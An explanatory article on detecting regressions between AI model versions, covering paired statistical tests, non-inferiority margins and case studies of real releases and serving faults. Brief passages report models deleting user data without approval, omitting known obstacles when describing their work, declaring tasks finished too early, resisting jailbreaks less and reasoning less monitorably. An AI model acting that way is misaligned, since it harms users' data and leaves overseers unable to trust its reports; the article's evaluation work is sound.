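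Harmon and colleagues add that a model may still have knowledge that it fails to produce on the test. Even a corrected flip rate therefore does not prove that the model has forgotten something.

### Testing the overall change

McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, checks whether chance could explain the difference between 60 losses and 80 gains. The test excludes the 860 items on which both versions had the same result. If neither version were better overall, each of the remaining 140 items would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

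McNemar's statistic = (80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 400/140 = 2.86

This gives a p-value of about 0.09, so two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 11%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The balance of the flips matters as well as their number. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example in which, on a 20-item test, one method fixes eight of another's errors and introduces one new error. The exact p-value is about 0.04, so these nine lopsided flips are stronger evidence of a difference than the 140 fairly even ones.

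Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form of the test, which checks only for a decline. In the example, 43% of the flips are negative, which is no evidence of a decline because it is below 50%. On real models, the test can detect small losses. One change to how a Llama model ran flipped 9.0% of the results and caused a net loss of 0.79 points over the 25,282 items (p ≈ 0.00002). Another change flipped 8.7% but caused no loss of accuracy, so a high flip rate alone doesn't show that a model got worse.

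A confidence interval is often more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the change might be. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0, and the variance of these values is the churn minus the square of the net change:

standard error = √((0.14 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 1.18 percentage points

95% interval = 2 ± 1.96 × 1.18 = −0.3 to +4.3 points

The new version may be anywhere from slightly worse than the old one to more than four points better. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions would give an interval of −1.4 to +5.4 points. Matching the items narrows the interval because both versions tend to get the same questions wrong.

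Averaging repeated runs can make smaller differences between versions detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises when a model answers the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise, but this is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to be significant if a tester treats the scores as unrelated. The threshold falls to about 8 points if the tester compares the results item by item, and to between 2 and 4 points if the tester also averages many runs.

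Suppose that prediction noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the example. If the average gain stayed at two points, running each version ten times would shrink the interval to between +0.7 and +3.3 points, and the gain would clearly be more than chance. But even a thousand runs would leave the data noise unchanged, because they wouldn't test the versions on different questions.

Testers should average the runs for each item before calculating the interval, instead of counting every run as a separate item. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applied McNemar's test to 500 pairs of runs per model, but these came from 100 tasks, with five pairs for each. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which pairs from the same task aren't. The paper acknowledges this and reports how many tasks improved or got worse.

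### Showing that a new version is not worse

A p-value of 0.09 doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because a small enough test can miss even a serious decline. To show that a new version is not meaningfully worse, testers need a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends basing the margin on what matters in practice, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) says testers must set it before anyone sees the data.

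The new version passes if the loss at the lower end of the confidence interval is smaller than the margin. In the example, that loss is 0.3 points, so the new version passes with a margin of one point but fails with a margin of 0.2. Even a small margin can permit many errors. At a million requests a day, a loss of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong answers daily.

Many developers use an easier rule and accept a new version unless a test detects harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) includes a calculation in which the true loss is 20 points, the margin is five, and the standard error is ten. The harmful version passes 56% of the time under the easier rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under a non-inferiority test. Using fewer items makes the easier rule easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder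 to pass.

Singh gives a formula for the number of items a test needs:

items needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin²

With 14% churn and a margin of two points, this comes to 2,164 items. Halving the margin to one point quadruples that to 8,656. A test of either size has an 80% chance of showing that the new version is non-inferior, if the two versions are equally accurate and testers allow a 5% risk of passing a version whose loss equals the margin. The new version in the example could pass with only 1,000 items because it happened to score two points higher than the old one.

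Singh uses the formula for a stricter purpose, to show that a compressed model is neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. The formula gives too few items for this. A test of 2,164 items would succeed only about 60% of the time, because it can now fail in either direction, and an 80% chance of success would require about 3,000 items.

The number of items needed depends more on churn than on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs only 749 items by the same formula, because compression typically flipped 4.8% of its results. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

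Margins also add up. If a developer allows a loss of one point at each of five releases, the fifth could be five points worse than the original even though every release passed its test. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with the same fixed version or setting a limit on the total loss.

### Breaking the result down by skill

An overall gain can hide a loss in one skill. Suppose the 1,000 items cover ten skills, with 100 items each, and on one skill the new version loses ten items and gains two. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04 for this skill, which would be significant at the 5% level if testers checked only that skill. But if they check all ten at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40%.

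Holm's method, which *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* applies to its 18 tests, controls this risk. Testers put the p-values in order and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.005 for the ten tests here. If the p-value is below that threshold, they compare the next one with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. By this standard, the loss of eight points is not significant. Even so, the best response is to test that skill again with more items rather than ignore the loss.

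Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine several tests into one verdict. Pooling all the items whose result flipped between versions works best when a decline affects many skills. Looking for the largest drop, relative to its standard error, works best when the decline affects only one. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, is a compromise between the two. The choice of method can change the verdict. For one compressed Llama model that lost only 0.11 points overall, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave 0.014, which suggests damage to one of the tasks. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, although this can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

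A developer who wants to guarantee that no skill has declined beyond the margin must require the new version to pass a non-inferiority test on every skill. Each test can keep its usual 5% level. Zhang and colleagues explain that a version with one damaged skill can pass overall only if it passes the test for that skill, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other skills are tested.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the "no detected harm" rule less safe, because the rule then requires stronger evidence of harm to flag any one skill. Zhang and colleagues simulated a version with 32 skills, one of which had declined by slightly more than the margin. With the correction, the rule accepted this version 99.7% of the time, while non-inferiority tests on all 32 skills accepted it 2.6% of the time.

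Good versions often fail a test that gives this guarantee. With 100 items per skill, 14% churn and a margin of two points, a version must score more than four points higher on every skill to pass. In an experiment with small networks that recognize handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three points. Every candidate failed, even in a follow-up in which average accuracy improved.

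Developers face a similar risk of error when they test many candidate versions on the same items and release any that passes. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. At the usual 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3%. Choosing one candidate using separate data and testing only that one also keeps the risk at 5% or less.

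### Finding the items that really changed

McNemar's test can show that a version has changed overall, but it can't show which of the 60 negative flips are lasting losses. Psychologists have a similar problem when judging whether a particular patient has improved. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described a reliable change index, which divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error expected from measurement noise. According to *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, an online reference page, if only noise affected patients' scores, the usual cutoff would classify 95% of them as unchanged and wrongly classify 2.5% as improved and 2.5% as worse.

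The same idea works for a test item if each version attempts it several times. A simple form of the index for K attempts, where p is the share that succeed, is:

index = (p_new − p_old) / √(p_old(1 − p_old)/K + p_new(1 − p_new)/K)

Suppose the old version succeeds on nine attempts out of ten and the new one on four. The index is −0.5/0.18 = −2.75, which is beyond the usual cutoff of −1.96, so the decline counts as reliable. If the new version succeeds on six attempts, the index is −1.65 and the decline could be noise.

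Sheng and Lu cite an April 2026 study that adapted the index to language models. The study used 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU benchmark, and sampled ten answers per item from each version at a temperature of 0.7. More than half the items were so easy or so hard for the models that the index could not measure a change. The study calls the rest analyzable.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
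|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| All items with no reliable change | 79% | 72% |
| Analyzable items that improved | 34% | 47% |
| Analyzable items that deteriorated | 28% | 39% |
| Median size of the change in success rate | 50 points | 90 points |

In both updates, the small average gain was the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual items. Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law. Success rates tended to rise on items the old version rarely got right and fall on items it usually got right. Some of this is inevitable, because a rate near zero has little room to fall and one near 100% has little room to rise.

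Two problems limit what the study can establish about losses. First, it gives conflicting counts of the Llama items that changed, 426 and 591. The lower count fits the table, where 79% of items are unchanged, but the higher one would leave only about 70% unchanged, so the Llama figures are uncertain. Second, the study used a permutation test, which shuffles the results at random, to estimate how many deteriorations would appear if the update had no real effect. Qwen had no more than that number, so the 39% is not good evidence that the update damaged its skills, even though many of the individual changes were large.

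The study also checked how well a single run of each version would detect changes, using the most likely token at every step. This comparison missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. If 500 out of 2,000 items had really changed, a comparison with these error rates would find 290 of them and wrongly flag 375 others. Some of the disagreement may come from the different temperature settings, and the index is also sometimes wrong.

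The study recommends running each item at least three times, which takes little extra compute and is more reliable than a single run. If both versions have an even chance of getting an item right, one run of each will produce a negative flip (the old version is right and the new one is wrong) 25% of the time. With three runs of each, the old version will get the item right every time and the new one will get it wrong every time in only 1.6% of cases.

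## What comparisons of real releases show

Researchers, developers and reviewers compare new releases with old ones in different ways. Researchers usually keep the prompt and test items the same and change only the model. Developers publish test results, but often change the tests between releases. Reviewers try the new version on their own work. All three groups have reported losses, but a lower score can mean that the new model has lost a skill, that an old prompt suits it less well, or that its answers have become shorter.

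### Successive versions grading search results

The study of relevance grading by Yu and colleagues covered far more than the Llama update described earlier. It tested 23 versions from six model lines on human-graded passages from 2019 and 2020. The researchers used two methods and kept the instructions fixed for each:

- UMBRELA asks the model for a grade in a single prompt.
- EXAM first has a model write questions that a relevant passage should answer. The model under test then rates how well the passage answers each one, and the method converts these ratings into a grade. The oldest version in each line wrote the questions, so only the grading changed from version to version.

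Newer versions did not consistently agree better with the human graders. This table gives results on the 2019 data for two of the lines, in order of release. Exact match is the share of passages that the model and the human graders graded the same. The correlation, which has a maximum of 1, shows how closely the model's grades rise and fall with the human ones.

| Version | UMBRELA, exact match | UMBRELA, correlation | EXAM, exact match |
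|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8% | 0.61 | 39.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 45.8% | 0.58 | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% | 0.58 | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 0.54 | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% | 0.55 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1% | 0.54 | 56.4% |

Exact match fell by 20 points under UMBRELA from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but rose by six under EXAM. On the 2020 data, it also fell under UMBRELA, from 60.3% to 38.7%, and rose under EXAM, from 50.4% to 51.4%. Gemini Flash Lite improved with every version, while Gemini Flash's UMBRELA result on the 2019 data peaked with version 3.6 and then fell slightly.

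The update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a regression rate of 28.0% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it fits their other figures only as a share of all passages. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of the passages correctly over the two years. Losing 28% of those would lower the score by 16 points, but it actually fell by about 21. If the 28.0% is a share of all passages, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly, and corrected the older model's grades on about 7% of all passages.

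Smaller updates caused fewer negative flips. When Gemini Flash went from version 3.7 to 3.8, only 2.3% of passages were negative flips under UMBRELA. But some updates caused more negative flips under EXAM than under UMBRELA. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the rate was 11.5% under EXAM and 4.8% under UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change at any step of EXAM's longer procedure can alter the final grade, while its explicit rules help when a model's overall judgment shifts a lot.

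They also measured regressions when a customer goes back to an older version. Returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 had a regression rate of 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. The regressions on returning are the upgrade's positive flips, so the gap between the two rates equals the 15-point rise in average accuracy. The two rates add up to a churn of 28.5%.

The researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 data to check for noise. The standard deviation of exact match was below 0.1 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the changes in Gemini's averages. They did not repeat the GPT runs. They also assumed that open-weight models would give identical answers at a temperature of zero, but the reruns in the previous section show that this is not always true. A 20-point fall is still far too large to be this kind of noise. The 2.3% for the last Gemini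 update is less certain, because the researchers reported how much the averages varied between runs but not how many individual grades changed.

### What went wrong in the grading

Yu and colleagues investigated the causes of regressions only for the Gemini Flash line. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the written reasoning of the old and new versions for 4,933 regressions under UMBRELA and 6,854 under EXAM, and asked it where the new version had gone wrong.

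| Method | Fault in the new version's grading | Share of regressions |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | gave too much weight to one keyword, condition or side topic | 31.3% |
| UMBRELA | applied the criteria too strictly | 13.9% |
| UMBRELA | matched words instead of meaning | 6.4% |
| EXAM | graded slightly relevant passages as irrelevant | 33.3% |
| EXAM | reasoned soundly, then gave a score that contradicted the reasoning | 18.3% |
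| EXAM | gave too much credit for a passing mention | 14.2% |

Few of these faults look like a loss of reading ability. A model that is too strict has moved the boundary between two grades, and one that contradicts its own reasoning has understood the passage but failed at the last step. But Gemini 3.8 Flash was partly explaining its own mistakes. It also had the human grade, so it would tend to find a fault even where that grade was debatable. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with its categories. The analysis did not include the GPT Mini line, so it can't explain the much larger fall there.

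### Lost skill or lost fit

Using the same prompt for every version removes one source of differences, but the results still depend on both the prompt and the model. UMBRELA reproduces a method that other researchers had tested on an early GPT model, so the prompt's wording may suit older models better.

The correlations suggest that much of the decline was a loss of fit. If a model started grading every passage one grade lower, exact match would change drastically but the correlation would stay the same. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, exact match under UMBRELA fell by 15 points while the correlation rose very slightly. Qwen3 could apparently still tell better passages from worse ones about as well, but it set the boundaries between grades differently. GPT-5 Mini's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.56, so it may have lost some skill as well. Under EXAM, its exact match improved but its correlation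 fell from 0.42 to 0.37.

Qwen3's result under EXAM is the strangest in the study. Exact match fell from 47.9% to 15.2%, then rose to 56.4% in the next version. Yu and colleagues don't explain it. It seems more likely to me that one version fit the rubric badly than that a skill disappeared and came back, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

To tell whether the new version lost a skill or just fits the old prompt less well, testers could tune a prompt for each version, with equal effort and on items not used in the comparison, and then run the comparison again. If the new version's score recovers, the problem was fit; if it stays low, a lost skill is more likely, though a better prompt might still exist. Yu and colleagues left prompt tuning to future work. The fixed-prompt result is still the one to use for a customer who plans to change only the model name, because it shows how the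 existing software will perform. Assigning a capability level requires the result with the best prompt for each version.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

An early dispute over a model update depended on the same distinction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, both models were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. As Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

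But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes and 0% by always answering no. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default answer had changed and that neither version could test for primes. In their view, a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, and fine-tuning changes which ones it displays.

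Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 randomly chosen composites between 1,000 and 20,000. On this version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it labeled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The June model had also stopped writing out its steps when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Asking for steps had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

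The revised test still doesn't show that the March version could recognize primes. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. GPT-4 attempted more than this but sometimes made errors. In one example, it wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

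The results of a second task in the same study are harder to explain by a default answer. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asked how many happy numbers there were in a short interval, GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. The March score would be hard to reach without doing the calculations. In June the model gave only a final answer, usually 0 or 1. This was a real loss of performance with that prompt, but the model may still have been able to do the calculations if made to write them out.

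In contrast, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it had tended to answer "no" before reasoning, and it sometimes reached the correct conclusion too late to count. These models are now obsolete, but the episode is still a good reason to include items whose correct answers differ and to read some of the responses before calling a lower score a lost skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that the distinction helps customers little, since their software can break either way.

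### Declines that developers report

Developers can test old and new versions under the same conditions and often have access to real conversations. They also choose which results to publish, so a decline they report is more informative than the absence of results for other skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes several declines. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship model of that release. Higher scores are better on every test in this table.

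| Test | Earlier version | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore, on deliberately difficult prompts | 0.800 (GPT-5.5) | 0.708 | names it as the exception to similar results elsewhere, without giving a cause |
| Not overwriting a user's changes | 0.88 (GPT-5.5) | 0.83 | trained the model to work more independently, without extra cautious instructions |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 0.977 (GPT-5.4) | 0.856 | none |

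The small loss of caution about overwriting was part of a trade-off. Both versions scored 0.44 when the test also required finishing the task correctly, so the number of fully successful attempts did not fall. If GPT-5.5's score still depended on the extra instructions, the comparison is also between two different setups.

On self-harm, the size of the measured loss depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The score had already dropped to 0.868 in GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol is almost unchanged from GPT-5.5 but 12 points below GPT-5.4. The mental health score fell from 0.985 in GPT-5.4 to 0.820 in GPT-5.5, then recovered to 0.991 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

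The scoring rule can greatly affect results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the test's criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The last column gives length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians.

| Version | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
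|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

Of the six models, GPT-5.1 has the highest HealthBench score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score fell by 7.5 points and the adjusted score by 0.7. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling for leading models. It recommends the Professional version, which it found better at predicting gains on its other tests. That is plausible, given the large improvement on the Professional version. But a developer that stops reporting an old test can no longer show that its models have kept the skills that test measured.

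The same system card reports conflicting results on sexual content. On difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.948 against 0.944. OpenAI also had the new model write the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and from this predicted that disallowed sexual content would increase from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Both results could be correct, because the difficult prompts are cases that earlier models handled badly, while the past conversations are ordinary ones. The increase could also be a false alarm, since OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories.

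Replays of coding work inside OpenAI showed another decline. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, although these remained rare. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence was partly responsible. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, but it may also make the model less likely to stop at a restriction.

Readers can't reliably find regressions by comparing scores from different system cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that it tests recent snapshots of older models, so their scores may differ from those first published. Published scores can also be wrong. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in its GPT-6 Astra system card because it had misconfigured the evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reported, without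 a benchmark score, that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores and poor reviews

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research. Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning games. According to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

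Improvement was less even in independent tests. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra gained five points on a broad index but none on an index of coding agents. Sol gained two points on the broad index but lost three on the coding index, mainly because of a 14-point drop on a test of questions about code, where it left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol had. This is stronger evidence of a regression than a general complaint, because the test compares named versions and the evaluators identified what was missing from the answers.

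OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card, which reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. The card also reports weaker resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

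Many early reviewers disliked working with Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints about unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the model declared finished too early. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called Astra OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without clear progress, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (极客公园, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

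Even the harshest critics of GPT-6.2 Astra thought it did some things well. The developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model launch ever, but 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that he also found it excellent at reviewing code, world-class at 3D and games, and much better than before at writing code. Another reviewer, in 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), tested the model and thought the criticism somewhat unfair.

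A model can score well and still get poor reviews because scores and reviews measure different things. A reasoning game has a fixed goal and checks success automatically, so the model never has to work out what a person meant or explain what it did. Mowshowitz describes Astra as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom, and reports that it has trouble working out what users want and is poorly aligned with their intentions. Yet he also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Astra scored 37.6% on a measure of alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A model could ask permission in an insurance task and still misread a vague request from a programmer.

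The reviews are good evidence of which problems people ran into, but weak evidence of how often they occurred or whether GPT-6 Astra would have avoided them. Reviewers chose their own tasks and often compared the new model with their memory of the old one. Some may have tested an earlier version than customers received, since OpenAI told reporters that certain reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. To check a complaint, a tester could give the original request to both released versions several times and ask people to rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

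## Finding the cause of a reported decline

Sending the same request to two released versions can show that the newer one does worse, but it can't explain a decline in a model whose version hasn't changed. Users often report such declines, and they are sometimes right. A company can change how long a model thinks, what instructions it receives and how much of a conversation it is given, and the computers that run the model can develop faults. Anthropic investigated two waves of complaints, in 2025 and 2026, and found six causes, none of which was a change to a model's weights.

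### Where a decline can arise

| Source | What may have changed | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the user has moved to a new version | the old version still passes the same test |
| Serving hardware and software | chips, compilers or compression of the model | the same version does worse on one platform than on another |
| Request routing | some requests go to unsuitable servers or to another model | some users or sessions have problems while others don't |
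| Default reasoning effort | the model thinks less before it answers | a higher setting restores the quality |
| System instructions | the product's standing instructions to the model | removing a line restores the quality |
| Memory handling | which parts of a conversation the product sends back to the model | long or resumed conversations fail, but new ones don't |
| The user's own prompts | instructions written for an older model no longer suit the new one | shorter or rewritten prompts work better |
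| Changed expectations | the user attempts harder work or notices more mistakes | people who compare old and new answers blind don't prefer the old ones |

Some of these changes happen without announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered system instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed one on a bad update, and the other two were blamed on rogue employees.

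### An order for the checks

An investigator should first collect the date, model ID, platform, product version and exact request behind each complaint. Four checks can then narrow down the cause:

1. Rerun a saved test on a fixed version, with the original items, prompts and settings, and several attempts per item. The weights behind a fixed model ID should not change, so a lower score than before suggests a fault in serving or routing. If only a newer version scores lower, its weights are the main suspect, since further training may have erased a skill, though the old prompts may also suit it less well.
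2. Call the model without the product around it. Developers can do this through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. If the model succeeds there but fails in the product, the cause is probably in the product.
3. Restore one change at a time. The investigator returns the effort setting, system instructions, memory handling, product version and user's prompts to their earlier state one by one, and repeats the test after each step.
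4. Compare platforms. Several cloud companies may offer the same model, and a difference between them points to hardware, serving software or routing.

The third check can fail if two changes do harm only when they occur together. In that case, the investigator can restore everything at once, confirm that the problem is gone, and then reintroduce the changes one by one. Customers can do most of this procedure themselves, but usually only the developer can restore hidden system instructions or inspect the routing.

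If no check finds a fault, changed expectations become a more likely explanation. But the fault may also be too rare for the test to catch, or may occur only in conditions that the test doesn't reproduce, and Anthropic ran into both problems.

### Server faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes three overlapping faults.

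| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
| Servers produced corrupted text | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not published | by September 2 |
| Software dropped the most likely token | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | not published | September 4 to 12 |

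The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a future context window of one million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more ordinary requests to them, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Two customers could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same model on the same day.

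The corrupted text came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in a program.

The third fault had the longest history. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the TPUs, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most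 likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

An ordinary benchmark could miss the routing fault. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test with 1,000 items has about eight misrouted items. Even if all eight answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, which could easily be noise. In the worst hour, about 160 items would have been misrouted, but only a test run at that time would have found them. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged response could still end with the right answer. Anthropic's privacy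 rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Comparing platforms would have been more informative. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, about a ninetieth of the overall peak, and affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI. The corrupted text did not appear on either platform. A developer whose requests failed on Anthropic's API but worked on Vertex AI would have had good reason to suspect the servers rather than the model.

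Anthropic responded mainly by changing where and how it tests. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous testing suits faults like the routing error, which did not exist until real traffic reached the servers. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and planned better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

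### Product changes in March and April 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so calling the model through it would have shown that the problem was in the products.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message. The change was a deliberate trade-off rather than a bug, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people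 stayed on the default, and on April 7 it restored high effort. The model's capability stayed the same throughout those five weeks, but most users got weaker results from it at the lower setting.

The fault in memory handling began on March 26. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see why it took its earlier steps. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Due to a bug, the product instead deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reported reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, since each deletion prevented the system from reusing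 text it had already processed.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a new session for each item would never trigger it, because the bug appears only after a session has sat idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. When they later asked Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code, with access to the relevant repositories, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

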